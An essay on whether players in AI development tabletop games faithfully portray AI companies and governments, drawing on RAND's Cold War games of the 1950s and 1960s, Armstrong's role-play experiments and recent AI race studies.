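# Do players in AI development games act as real AI companies and governments would? Evidence from Cold War crisis games

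## What it means to play a role faithfully, and how to test it

In AI development games, people play the roles of AI companies, governments and sometimes AI systems as the technology advances. These games descend from the political-military games that American researchers and officials began to play in the 1950s. In those earlier games, teams acted out crises between the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies.

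Most organisers of AI games want to teach, but some also draw conclusions about the world. *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) reports two from the developers of Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race. The developers said that tech firms stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally, and that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader. Both conclusions are based on what players did, so they are evidence about real companies and governments only if the players chose roughly as those actors would have. This match is called role fidelity, and whether players achieve it is an empirical question.

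### How a free-form game runs

In a free-form game, also called a crisis game, players may propose any plausible move and the organisers judge its effects. Bloomfield ran several such games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then explained the procedure to the US Army War College in *Political Gaming* (1959). The organisers first pick a problem and form a team for each relevant government or group of governments. His group's game in autumn 1958 lasted three days, had ten teams and began with a coup against the regime in Poland. Players often learn the scenario from a bundle of invented press releases, which start a couple of days before the crisis and gather pace. Bloomfield preferred to hide the subject until then, so that people would react without preparation. Each team then wrote down its goals, its reading of the situation and how it expected events to unfold.

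The teams then make their moves. Each team writes down what it wants to do and submits it to the control team, the organisers who run the game. The control team rules on whether moves are plausible and usually speaks for every actor without a team. In some games, a second group of organisers introduced new problems whenever play slowed. An hour of play could represent a week or a month, with an umpire announcing what had happened in between. After the last move, the teams meet to learn one another's plans and explain their choices. According to Bloomfield, most participants thought this discussion was the most valuable stage.

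The control team strongly influences how a game ends. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, describes umpires who decide what situation the game must reach to serve the sponsor's purposes, then work backwards to what "must have happened" to get there. He therefore gives the outcome of such a game less weight than that of a game with fixed rules, and says it cannot show who would win.

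An AI development game adds company teams and often a chart of technologies, which teams unlock by committing research effort openly or in secret (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*). Some versions also split a company into separate roles. The event page for an *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, for example, lists roles for a company's leadership and its safety team, as well as for the US government, China and the press.

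### Role adoption, portrayal accuracy and game artefacts

Role fidelity is how closely a player's choices match those the real person or organization would make in the same situation. It requires role adoption, which means the player pursues the role's goals and respects its constraints instead of following personal preferences. It also requires portrayal accuracy, which means the player correctly understands what the real person or organization wants, knows and can do.

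Players can set aside their own opinions without understanding the actor they represent, and vice versa. A player may sincerely try to act as the Chinese leadership would and still get it wrong because they imagine a leadership with different fears from the real one. A China specialist who understands the leadership very well may steer towards a treaty because they would like to see one.

Instructions mostly affect role adoption. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, told players to bring about a world in line with their role's goals while taking account of real-world constraints. Cold War organisers had a stricter version, called predicted strategy, in which players do what they judge the represented government would do, not what they think best. Neither instruction supplies knowledge that a player lacks. Bloomfield saw no assurance that "culture-bound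 Americans" would react like people shaped by very different societies. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, a catalogue of the ways military games fail, warn of two opposite errors in playing Red, the opponent's team. Players may mirror-image, giving the enemy their own way of thinking, or follow the enemy's accepted doctrine too rigidly.

In AI games, players may know too little even about roles in their own society. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but lacked this understanding of tech company chief executives and heads of AI labs. Players' seniority also matters. Weuve and colleagues would accept a former ambassador as president in a large political game, but probably not a junior naval officer, because people who play far above their experience drift towards making decisions at the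 level they know. An engineer playing a chief executive might well do the same.

A game artefact is behaviour that comes from the rules, time limits, scoring or organisers rather than from the role or the player. (Rubel uses the term more widely, to include careless or untrained play.) *Wargame Pathologies* describes a naval officer in a computerised training game who kept his radars off until he saw the computer switch from two-minute turns to thirty-second turns. He knew from the switch that missiles were on their way, a warning no captain at sea would get, so he turned the radars on and fired.

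Other artefacts are harder to spot. Rubel writes that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake, partly because a game with a fixed end or a victory condition (a result that the rules define as winning) has no "tomorrow" to plan for. This worry applies with some force to an AI game that stops once a team has built the most powerful system on the chart, because no player has to live with that system afterwards.

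### Five tests

Nobody can read fidelity off a single game. The evidence has to come from comparisons, and five are useful.

1. Compare play with the real actor's decision. This measures fidelity most directly, but it needs a decision that someone has already taken and that players do not recognise. Armstrong (1977), in *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, recounts an experiment in which people played Mexico's leader in a disguised version of the events before the United States annexed Texas. They chose a response from 1 (peaceful) to 11 (warlike). Historians thought 1 or 2 best, and 1% of players chose it. The real decision rated about 4 or 5, and so did the choices of 57% of players. They had reproduced a disastrous mistake, which is what fidelity sometimes demands.

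2. Give the same role to different kinds of player. If the role governs the choice, generals and students should play it alike. They may not: in the RAND Corporation's rival Cold War games, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and social scientists held back. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the idea to machines, comparing language models with people in the role of a company in an AI race, and reports more extreme policies from the models. Agreement between groups is weaker evidence than disagreement, since generals and students can share a false picture.

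3. Give the same player different roles. Someone who has adopted a role should behave differently after changing seats. Bloomfield once cast a strongly anti-American foreign student as the American Secretary of State and watched him begin to act responsibly in the post as the crisis bore down on him. It is a single anecdote from the man who ran the game, and it bears on role adoption only. A real Secretary of State might have done something else.

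4. Compare a player's stated views with that player's moves. If the moves simply follow the views, the player is probably playing themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a measured trait in place of stated views. They paired people in a simplified race between two companies and gauged each person's appetite for risk with a separate task. Among 338 participants, that appetite did not significantly predict who chose the Unsafe option. The rival's previous choice did.

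5. Change the rules and keep the roles. If behaviour shifts when only the scoring or the clock has changed, it was at least partly an artefact. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, designed a crisis game for RAND so that they could alter key variables and run it again.

The AI race experiment also shows how much a game's findings depend on which rule the designer changes. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the maximum risk that a company ran by playing Unsafe, but kept the contest itself fixed. They found no significant difference in behaviour between a ceiling of 60% and one of 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reproduces the game, lists the payoffs. In each round, depending on the rival's choice, Unsafe earned 2.4 or 2.0 where Safe earned 1.0 or 0.6, and the company in front at the end took a prize of 100. Before counting the risk, Unsafe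 therefore earned more in every round, whatever the rival did. The experiment was not designed to test how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe without the prize.

Jones (1985), in *On Free-Form Gaming*, lists among the limitations of free-form games that they are poorly suited to rigorous comparison with one another. By the third move, two teams with the same role may face quite different situations. Comparing first moves partly avoids this problem, because at that point every team has seen only the scenario.

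### Twenty teams and one risky system

Suppose twenty teams, in separate runs, each play the leaders of an AI company that has a system its own safety staff consider risky. The first company to reach the most advanced level of AI wins the game, and all twenty teams deploy the system.

If the runs are independent, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of similar teams would hold back under the same conditions. But three explanations predict the result equally well. The teams may have followed their role's incentives, understanding that any company with investors to satisfy and a rival close behind would deploy. The players may have followed their own preferences, because people who volunteer for AI games like bold moves and want to see what the system can do. Or they may have responded to the scoring rule, because a team that waits will probably lose.

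Say that each explanation gives any one team a 95% chance of deploying. Then each gives the full set of twenty a chance of $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, and the result leaves the odds between the three exactly where they were. Another hundred teams under the same rules would not move them either. A change in the game might:

| Change to the game | If role incentives drive deployment | If players' preferences do | If the scoring rule does |
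|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit different kinds of player | Teams still deploy | Rates differ between groups | Teams still deploy |
| Move the same players to a regulator's team | They try to stop deployment | They go on favouring it | They do whatever wins for a regulator |
| Record players' own views beforehand | Even opponents of deployment deploy | Players favoured deployment all along | Even opponents of deployment deploy |
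| Remove the win for being first | Teams still deploy | Teams still deploy | Many teams wait |

Changing the scoring would separate the third explanation from the other two, and changing the players would separate out the second. A designer could do both in twenty runs, the same number as before, by testing two kinds of player with and without the victory condition and running each combination five times. Five runs per combination would be enough to detect only a large effect. If nearly every team still deployed, role incentives would be the best explanation left, but only as the briefing sheet described them and the players understood them. If all the teams shared the same false picture of how AI companies decide, only a comparison with a real company's decision would expose it.

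Armstrong ran a similar test based on a drug company. Groups of students and managers played the board of Upjohn, which sold a profitable drug, Panalba, that sometimes killed patients and offered no benefit over competitors' drugs. None of the 57 groups in the standard version withdrew the drug, and 79% chose to fight a ban, as Upjohn had. Two results suggest that the players' own preferences did not cause these choices. Neither nationality nor age made a significant difference, and of 71 people who only read about the case, 97% called the company's decision irresponsible and 2% said they would have made it.

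Armstrong then rewrote the role. He told some boards that their duty ran to customers, employees and others as well as stockholders, and gave other boards members who represented those groups. Both kinds of board also received figures for the harm to each group. The share of boards that fought the ban fell to 22% (of 116). This evidence has weaknesses, since Armstrong instructed three of the seven board members in the standard version to start out favouring the drug, and he deliberately chose an extreme decision. Even so, whoever writes the company's briefing sheet in an AI game may determine whether the company deploys.

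### Training, exploring and forecasting

How much faithful role-play matters depends on the game's purpose. A game can train people without high fidelity, because they practice deciding under pressure whether or not their opponent is realistic. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to prepare the commanders who won the Pacific war. They attribute this to players living through a story and answering for their choices in it. But players can also learn something false from a vivid game. Their example is Dark Winter, a smallpox game of June 2001 in which former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The game assumed a transmission rate that they consider far too high, and Nunn later told Congress about the desperation he had seen.

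A game meant to explore options needs even less fidelity. It succeeds if it reveals an overlooked option that is possible, even if a player reached it through odd reasoning. In 1958 some of Bloomfield's MIT students anticipated the revolt of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, a move the umpires had doubted was plausible.

Forecasting what AI companies will probably do, or how often a race will end in war, is different because it requires fidelity from every team whose choices affect the result, and from the control team that stands in for everyone else. The early practitioners were wary of using games this way. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, named education, testing strategies and discovering research problems as the benefits of RAND's games, and Bloomfield called the idea of predicting the future by gaming "the ultimate temerity". It is easy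 to slip into forecasting without noticing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe their game as designed primarily for teaching, and in the same paper offer its recurring patterns to policymakers as "valuable foresight". Any single game can raise the possibility that a company might neglect safety while praising it to governments, but the claim that companies generally will do so is a forecast.

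## RAND's two Cold War games of 1954 to 1956

RAND grew out of a collaboration between the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company just after the Second World War. According to Dayé's *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (2020), past wars seemed a poor guide to the future, so RAND's researchers looked for methods that could replace experience. Some of them wanted to use games for forecasting, but Goldhamer and Speier did not. In 1954 RAND's mathematicians built a Cold War Game, or COW. The social scientists thought the design was ridiculous and built their own game, which they also called COW. Players started nuclear wars more than once in the mathematicians' game but never in the social scientists' game.

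### The mathematicians' game

Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, thought a game could predict where an American strategy was likely to lead if one player followed that set strategy and the others imitated the reactions of other countries as closely as possible. This requires role fidelity from everyone except the American player, but the design gave players little to imitate. The political scientist John Emery, who reconstructed both games from RAND's archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, found that Helmer wanted political experts to help build the model but not to use their judgment during play. Helmer described the player as "something like an analogue computer" that takes in stimuli and puts out decisions.

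The main game lasted two weeks. Each player represented a centre of power rather than a single government, and together they managed nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies. They could trade, form alliances, organise strikes and sabotage, overthrow governments, acquire foreign bases and fight conventional or atomic wars. They played in the open, and each could see as much of the others' boards as the room allowed. Staff at the host laboratory objected that this openness made it "just a game" and left the referees no control over what players knew.

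The rules also fixed the damage from a hydrogen-bomb attack:

| Attack | Capital lost | Population lost | Military forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: nobody has hit the attacker yet that year, or hit the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Level 2: otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Level 3: all cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

If a country suffered several attacks in one year, only the worst counted.

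Emery argues that the table made the horrors of nuclear war look certain and manageable. The table's top two rows also favour whoever strikes first. Suppose two undamaged countries attack each other in the same year. The first to strike destroys half of its rival's capital and 30% of the rival's population and forces. The rival has now been hit, so its reply falls under the second row and destroys only 30% of the attacker's capital and 15% of the attacker's population and forces. A player who cared about relative power could therefore gain by striking first.

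In one early round, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing a "synthetic Middle East", occupied both countries. The table may not explain this round, because it comes from rules dated 1955 and the round had begun by May 1954. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended when atomic war broke out.

The only political scientist among the players complained that the game left no room for real political action. Helmer answered that players had bribed, threatened and subverted one another throughout, and that he had never aimed for detailed realism. But if he gave up realism, he also gave up his way of making predictions, because a player who isn't imitating a particular government cannot show how the Soviet government would react to an American strategy.

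### The social scientists' game

Speier had worked for several government agencies during the war, and Goldhamer had taken part in the Korean armistice talks. Both had seen officials make decisions for reasons that no calculation of power would capture. *The Night Watchman* (Bessner 2013), a biography of Speier, reports that he found game theory useful but complained of "ignorant mathematicians" who ignored the history behind policymakers' choices. Even so, the social scientists borrowed gaming from the quantitative researchers they opposed. Gaming was already common practice throughout RAND, according to *Organizing Complexity*, an article on the rift between the two groups.

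In Goldhamer and Speier's version, teams played the executive branches of the American, Soviet and Western European governments. They reported that every player had spent time in the country concerned and knew its political system and many members of its ruling groups. According to Bessner, players had to use this expert knowledge to justify every move in writing, which kept them from doing anything outrageous. Players submitted their moves in secret to referees, who served as the control team and decided whether to tell the other teams the whole move, part of it or something false.

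A separate Committee on Nature supplied events that no government controls, such as famines, riots, inventions and the deaths of leaders. Goldhamer kept the pace slow because he thought the arguments between players and referees would be the most useful product. The referees could return to an earlier move and continue the game differently from there.

The group played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two rounds lasted a few days each and mainly tested the design. A dozen RAND staff spent about half their time on the third round for four weeks. The fourth took up most of April 1956, and three senior foreign service officers joined the RAND specialists. Each government team in that round had three members.

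Every team except the American one had to follow predicted strategy, meaning it did what it judged its government would do. The American team could pursue whatever strategy it thought best, without following any administration's policy or worrying about domestic politics. The designers wanted to test many American strategies against realistic opponents, so their plan resembled Helmer's, except that they relied on expert judgment to make the opponents realistic. Bloomfield later called the American team's approach a "deviant strategy".

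Because of this exemption, the American team's moves show what three specialists thought wise and are only weak evidence of what President Eisenhower's government would have done. The same would be true of an AI game that let one company's team follow the safest plan it could devise while the rival teams tried to behave realistically.

### Bold critics, cautious players

W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, reviewed the games in 1958. He reported that people who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in the classroom or in print, and had accused Western leaders of timidity, usually became as cautious as those leaders once they had to make policy in the game. He attributed this to "a sense of crushing responsibility" that made play exhausting.

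This is better evidence of role adoption than the absence of nuclear war. If hawks had launched missiles and doves had refused, the game would have shown only the views players already held. Davison compared players with themselves, so differences in temperament or training between them cannot explain the change. Something about holding office in the game moved players away from the views they brought to it, as we would expect if they were adopting their roles.

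Davison did not say how many players changed or which teams they were on, so it is hard to tell how much his remark shows. A hawk on the Soviet or European team may have played cautiously because the instructions required a faithful portrayal of a cautious government, which would be role adoption in the full sense. A hawk on the American team was free to be as bold as he liked, so his caution must have had another source. Perhaps he felt responsible for the country, or perhaps he did not want to defend a reckless move in writing to colleagues who knew the subject. The second motive would make his caution partly an artefact of the game.

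Players may also have changed their minds. Davison wrote that they judged real foreign policy differently after the game than before it. In a later game at MIT, a graduate student and loyal Democrat who had played the United States burst out, "For the first time in my life I sympathize with John Foster Dulles." Dulles was Eisenhower's Secretary of State. A player who had only adopted a role should drop its outlook soon after the game. If the new outlook lasts, the player has probably learned something from the game, and the cautious moves may have expressed the player's own revised opinion. Organisers could distinguish role-playing from a change of mind by asking players, halfway through, both what their government would do and what they would do themselves.

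### Did immersion keep the peace?

Emery attributes the contrast between the two games to how immersed the players were. The social scientists' players faced real countries, surprises and believable opponents. He thinks this made them feel how serious their decisions were and imagine the people who would suffer, which engaged their moral judgment. The mathematicians' players worked with percentages and launched with few qualms. Emery draws on Aristotle's idea that good choices depend on judging particular circumstances, and on Hume's that morality depends on sympathy.

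The players' testimony partly supports this. Davison described crushing responsibility, and Goldhamer and Speier thought the game taught players about the "moral and intellectual difficulties" of foreign policy. But the surviving records of both games contain no explicit argument about the morality of nuclear weapons, so Emery has to infer moral judgment from what players did and how they said they felt. That inference is uncertain, because a player terrified of Soviet retaliation would also have felt a heavy responsibility.

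He concedes that self-interest is at least as plausible a motive for restraint, but argues that it should have restrained players in both games, and it did not. This argument is central to his case, and it fails if nuclear war was worse for players in one game than in the other. Under the 1955 table, a hydrogen-bomb attack never killed more than 40% of a country's population, and at the lower levels the first to strike did better than the victim. The social scientists set no such limit on the damage, and their American and European players worried about huge casualties from an atomic war in Europe. Entirely selfish players might well have attacked in the mathematicians' game and held back in the social scientists'.

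The games also differed in almost every other way. One had a single political scientist among its players, while the other had area specialists and diplomats, who may have been more careful under any rules. The instructions differed too, and a Soviet team that sincerely tried to do what Moscow would do in 1956 had good reason not to start a nuclear war, whatever its members felt. The social scientists' referees could also reject implausible moves. Emery mentions no nuclear strike that they rejected, but players who expected a refusal would not have proposed one.

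The social scientists' players may also never have had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the fourth round, the Soviet team modernised its forces but followed a "peaceful" foreign policy with no sensational aggression. The NATO teams spent their time arguing about whether their strategy for a war in Europe made sense and whether to pay for it. Nobody had to choose whether to stop an invasion with nuclear weapons, so the round is little evidence of what the players would have done if faced with one.

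Four rounds are also very few. Even if they were independent, four games without nuclear use would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with nuclear use in up to 53% of such games, or up to 78% if we count only the two full-length rounds. The rounds were not independent, since at least one player, Paul Kecskemeti, took part in all four. We cannot calculate a rate for the mathematicians' game because we have reports of several nuclear wars but no total number of rounds.

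The mathematicians recorded their whole two-week game, but RAND no longer had a machine that could play the 1954 recordings. They might have shown whether players calculated, argued or laughed as they launched. Emery allows that the players may not have taken the game seriously, or may have been deliberately testing its limits.

There is also reason to doubt both steps in his argument, that realism makes players emotional and that emotion makes them restrained. *Command and Control*, an essay in Real Life by the historian Jeremy Antley, describes RAND researchers who found that abstract games with fixed rules could be intensely emotional. One of them, Robert Specht, called the experience "traumatic". Antley compares it to Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, in which players make secret alliances and break them. People come away shocked at how ruthless they were,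 so a game can involve its players emotionally and still bring out their worst behaviour. Players also cared a great deal about the later MIT games that Reid Pauly studied, and nuclear weapons were used in two of those 26 games.

Immersion probably made some players more careful, because Davison saw people change in ways that recruitment cannot explain. It is much less clear that immersion explains why only one of the games went nuclear. Predicted strategy, referees and a mild Soviet team might have been enough to keep the peace even if the players had not been immersed.

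### What caution leaves open

Even if Emery is right that the players felt much as real leaders would, they could still have been wrong about what those leaders wanted. No nuclear war broke out in the games or in the real world in 1955 and 1956, but that is very weak evidence that the players portrayed the leaders accurately. A team that badly misunderstood the Soviet leadership could also have got through a month of play without a nuclear war.

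Bloomfield reported that three more specific developments in the 1956 game soon appeared in the news: a withdrawal of small Soviet contingents from Germany, deep disagreement within NATO about using force against Nasser's Egypt, and rapid Soviet progress in technology. The French team's unstable commitments exasperated the American players, and Joseph Goldsen, one of those players, thought this reproduced the real alliance "almost all too well". These successes suggest that the players knew their subject. But the successes were picked out afterwards, with no list of the predictions that failed, and the best of them concern America's allies, whom the players could observe much more easily than the Kremlin.

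The Soviet team in the fourth round consisted of an American diplomat and two RAND analysts. In June 1955 Speier, one of the three referees, wrote for a panel advising Eisenhower's staff that Soviet leaders would talk of relaxing tensions only to deceive the West or gain some other advantage. Less than a year later, the Soviet team took a peaceful line, went on arming and divided NATO. This may have been a shrewd forecast, but the players may also have been acting out a theory that was popular at RAND and that they believed, with the approval of a referee who believed it too. Bessner argues that Speier never stopped comparing the Soviet Union to Nazi Germany and could not see how it was changing. If his colleagues made the same mistake, more rounds with the same people would have repeated it.

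Emery notes that the social scientists' game also left out nuclear accidents and launches caused by misperception. Real leaders as careful as the players could still have ended up in a nuclear war because of a faulty weapon or a false alarm.

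## RAND's European crisis games and the 1964 dispute over their value

RAND's later games dealt with a single crisis instead of the whole Cold War. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three of them, about imaginary clashes between the United States and the Soviet Union in Europe between 1966 and 1969. Players could escalate a crisis to limited war, with or without tactical nuclear weapons, or to general war. William Jones designed the procedures. The participants included Helmer, from the mathematicians' Cold War Game, and Robert Levine, who argued against gaming as a research tool in 1964.

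The Air Force paid for the work, and one aim was to learn what forces the United States would need in a crisis. But the 1964 report is about method, and in it Averch and Lavin tried to separate behaviour that was an artefact of their own games from behaviour with parallels in real crises.

### Three designs

The North Flank game was about a fictional crisis set in northern Europe in 1966. Play took only two afternoons so that busy specialists could attend. Blue represented the United States and Norway, Red represented the Soviet Union, and each team had five members. The control team played every other country. Each team had about an hour to agree on plans for the next stage of the crisis. Then everyone met in one room, where both teams explained their plans and the control team announced what had happened.

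This worked badly. The team leaders had too little time to settle disagreements and were reluctant to impose a decision. Plans were supposed to be secret, but each team knew what the other was planning, and this affected its own next plan. The rules also had no adequate way to represent negotiation, so the players increasingly worked out how well each side's forces would perform.

For the Central Front game, the teams met separately on five successive mornings. Each captain now had to produce a single decision, usually by vote. The teams could send each other messages if the control team approved them. A member of the control team sat with each side to record its arguments, including those it rejected, and to speak for its allies. Both teams planned at the same time, and the control team then worked out how the two plans would interact and advanced the date in the game. Players objected that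 a real government would keep changing its plan as news came in.

The South Flank game lasted two weeks. Blue and Red met on alternate mornings, which gave each team time to do research and respond to the other's latest move. Blue now had a political section, with a president and a secretary of state, and under it a military section, with a secretary of defense and a chief of staff. The two sections could communicate only in writing, which the control team screened, or through formal meetings between one member of each, which it monitored.

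Averch and Lavin liked this version best. Giving the Blue players government offices probably helped them adopt their roles, since a secretary of defense has a more definite job than "a member of the American team". The Red players had no offices, and their decision-making suffered by comparison. Blue's military section also had poor information about Red, because all of it came through the control team and Blue's own political section.

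### Why the crises escalated

The crises broke out in places where the United States was at a military disadvantage but had publicly promised to defend its interests. Blue therefore cared less about the territory than about showing it would keep its promises. It insisted that Red restore the previous situation before any negotiation. Red offered only to negotiate about this once there was a ceasefire, which Blue thought Red would use to consolidate its gains.

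Escalation divided the Blue teams more than any other issue. Some players wanted to add pressure in the smallest possible steps, which would test Red's intentions at little risk and give Red chances to back down. Others replied that Red could predict small steps and match them, because it was stronger locally. They preferred large jumps, so that Red could not calculate the risk of continuing. The compromise was to take small steps first and make large jumps if those failed.

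Red mostly answered tit for tat, matching each Blue move or doing slightly less. After a few such exchanges, Blue decided that more low-level pressure was pointless and jumped to a higher level without testing Red's intentions further. Yet Red was usually willing to settle for minor political gains, so the risks it ran were far out of proportion to what it wanted. Averch and Lavin concluded that Red's policy amounted to choosing rapid escalation, though it could have had that effect without anyone on the Red team wanting it.

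Diplomacy might have cleared up the misunderstanding, but the rules allowed little of it. Red and Blue could exchange only formal notes and messages on the "hot line", the direct link between Washington and Moscow, and the control team screened both. Ambassadors could not talk privately, and neither side could sound out the other through an intermediary it could later disown. A team that received a conciliatory note had no good way to find out why the other side had sent it.

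Players therefore tended to read a note without a military move as a sign of weakness. If the sender added a firm military move, the other side concluded that the sender was willing to escalate. Teams found it hard to show that they were determined but would rather settle. Teams that waited for tensions to ease also often lost good options.

Averch and Lavin found that the Central Front game exaggerated the players' narrow focus on one place and one kind of action. A small team lacked expertise in many areas of foreign policy and had little reason to try something unfamiliar. Time pressure made the focus narrower still, because measures with slow or diffuse effects probably seemed irrelevant to a game that would end by the end of the week.

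Similar moves appeared in all three games, even though the playing time grew from two afternoons to two weeks, separate planning replaced open plans, and Blue acquired offices. That suggests the shortage of time was not the only cause of these moves. But each game also had a different crisis, and some people played in all three. All three games limited diplomacy, so comparing them cannot show how much those limits contributed. Averch and Lavin suggested letting members of Red and Blue confer directly while the control team listened. Replaying the South Flank crisis with only that change would have been a much better test.

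### The control team's part

The control team spoke for all the allies, the United Nations and public opinion. It also knew both sides' plans, so it could not decide as Norway or Bulgaria would have with less information. Averch and Lavin thought it could reasonably describe an important third country only as silent or as wavering. Red and Blue drew conclusions from both descriptions, so neither was neutral.

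In the South Flank game, Blue sent a diplomatic note to a country played by the control team and got no reply, while Red heard that the same country's loyalty was wavering. Blue took steps it might not otherwise have taken, and Red told the control team it was willing to yield to Blue's terms. The control team then changed the country's behaviour so that the exercise could continue, and only this change made both sides' judgments of the country wrong.

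So the players had come close to ending the crisis, and the organisers stopped them. This was reasonable if the purpose was to give the players more decisions to discuss, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how often such crises end peacefully. Suppose that, at each move, a game has a 20% chance of going to war and a 30% chance of a settlement, and otherwise continues. Over five moves, about 39% of games will end in war. If the control team undoes every settlement, the figure rises to about 67%, even though the players are no more warlike.

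RAND's designers came to treat this sort of pressure as a normal technique. Peter deLeon's *Scenario Designs* (1973), a RAND overview of how to write scenarios, called it the "control goad". *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a collection of blog posts about gaming, explains that the control team gives players incentives to act if they are too "reticent or cautious". Davison had been struck by the caution of RAND's earlier players, which a control team using the goad would have tried to overcome. The organisers of an AI game face the same temptation if every company agrees within the first hour of play to pause development.

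### Comparison with real crises

Averch and Lavin thought Blue's conduct had clear historical parallels, since the United States had often threatened violence to preserve the balance of power in Europe, especially over Berlin. This is weak evidence that the players acted as a real government would. American defence analysts already knew that history, and Blue's conduct resembled a general policy rather than a particular decision that the players had to reproduce without knowing about it.

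Red also resembled the Soviet government in looking for chances to undermine American commitments. But Averch and Lavin knew of no crisis in which the Soviet Union had persisted as much as Red did. Tit for tat was more common in the games than in history. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, Khrushchev did not answer American pressure with pressure on Berlin, as a leader following tit for tat might have. Doing so would have greatly increased the risk of nuclear war.

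The Red players probably acted as they did partly because they did not understand the people they were playing. Averch and Lavin wrote of the "usual inability" of a Red team to simulate Soviet values and interests. Tit for tat is an easy policy for such a team because it does not require predicting how the adversary will behave. Averch and Lavin also noted that Soviet leaders had often accepted a loss of face when a direct confrontation with the United States might threaten the state or the party. Red refused to lose face even when the stakes were much smaller. They proposed putting specialists on the Soviet Union on Red teams, or building a model of the Soviet bureaucracy into the game.

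They did not rule out that the Soviet government might later behave as Red had, since it might take more risks if it felt stronger. They thought escalation might be much slower in a real crisis, where governments would have more diplomatic options at each level of violence, but left open whether it would also stop at a lower level, because both superpowers had so much at stake in Europe and could misjudge each other there.

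They also thought that some unpleasant features of the games were realistic. Real leaders also run short of time, fix on one problem and fail to examine alternatives. American presidents often handle crises with improvised groups, and a small team of players resembles such a group more than it resembles a whole government. Real governments also misread each other. After the Cuban crisis, Kennedy said that the two sides had been badly out of touch. But the players had few of the many ways that real governments have to correct a first impression.

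The Cuban missile crisis also shows how hard it is to judge a game against the historical record. Red and Blue rarely offered each other a graceful way out. Averch and Lavin thought this might be realistic, partly because the United States did not seem to have offered the Soviet Union one over Cuba. But Robert Kennedy had privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and the two governments kept this secret for years. The games had no channel for such a private assurance, so the lack of graceful exits now looks more like an artefact of their design.

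Averch and Lavin denied that their games could predict crises and called such games "doubtful sources, of themselves, of conclusions on crisis phenomena". Their players lacked the experience of senior officials, nobody could reproduce the emotions of a real crisis, and decisions in the game did not meet the resistance that even a president's orders sometimes meet. They thought games were useful for finding questions and generating hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

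The same report nevertheless draws a lesson for military planners from the games, which "consistently suggested" that political leaders would need to expand local forces very quickly. This may well be true, and one argument for it does not depend on role-playing. A former player interviewed by the broadcaster WGBH recalled learning that a platoon could often be enough if it was available within a day, whereas a later response needed a larger unit. But the games probably exaggerated how often leaders would need troops, because they made it so difficult to settle anything by talking.

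### Levine, Schelling and Jones

In 1964 Levine, Jones and the economist Thomas Schelling argued about the value of crisis games in drafts sent through RAND's internal mail. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post about the exchange, reports that Levine thought in 1991 that the issues were still relevant and republished all of it as *Crisis games 27 years later*.

Levine worried that a game makes a plausible sequence of events seem probable, because players experience one possible crisis in detail and it becomes more real to them than all the crises nobody played. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* connects this with a later psychological finding that people judge an event more likely when they can picture it more easily. If that is right, the vividness that helps people learn from a game also makes it a bad guide to probabilities. Playing many different crises would help a little,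 but most people play only one or two.

Levine also complained of "ersatz history" and "ersatz people", meaning that the scenarios departed a long way from present events and the players were unlike the officials they represented. Averch and Lavin admitted much the same about their players, but they still thought games could generate useful hypotheses. Levine thought the biases made games less useful even for that purpose.

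Schelling defended games by arguing that players can bluff, bargain and misunderstand each other in ways that no analyst could plan alone. A game in his sense needs at least two groups that make decisions separately, without knowing each other's plans, arguments or information. He compared the lone analyst to an artist who has hidden a face in a picture. The artist cannot judge how hard the face is to find, because he cannot stop seeing it, so he has to show the picture to someone else. Similarly, someone who drafts a diplomatic warning knows what it means and needs another reader to find out whether the meaning is obvious.

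This defence depends very little on players acting as their real counterparts would. Two teams can misunderstand each other whether they follow the strategy they predict their countries would choose or, as Schelling had allowed in *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory* (1961), the one they believe their countries ought to choose. Realistic play also matters little when a game is meant to turn up new options. Schelling said, in a line quoted in Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*, that nobody can draw up "a list of things that would never occur to him".

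But it justifies only modest conclusions. Blue's players took a conciliatory note for weakness, which shows that intelligent people could misread such a note, but not that an American president with an ambassador in Moscow to consult would do so. The misunderstanding also has to result from putting the teams in separate rooms. If the control team causes it, an analyst learns only about the control team. Averch and Lavin thought some of the misperceptions in RAND's games lasted because the control team blocked information that real governments would have had.

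Jones responded to the charge of ersatz history. He argued that a designer could get a reasonable scenario for a few years ahead by starting from current newspapers and adding only future equipment. He wrote that the Arab-Israeli conflict would probably still exist in 1970 and that Greece and Turkey would probably still disagree about Cyprus, and he was right about both. He did not think games were a perfect way to decide what forces and weapons to buy, but he thought some alternatives were worse, such as preparing to fight the last war again. He knew of no other method that gave him even the limited confidence he had in games.

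Jones was therefore making a stronger claim for games than Schelling needed to make. If planners are to choose weapons partly on the basis of a game, it must provide some evidence of what governments are likely to do. But Jones defended only the realism of the scenario. A crisis over Cyprus can be realistic even if the people playing the Soviet leadership have no idea how it would respond.

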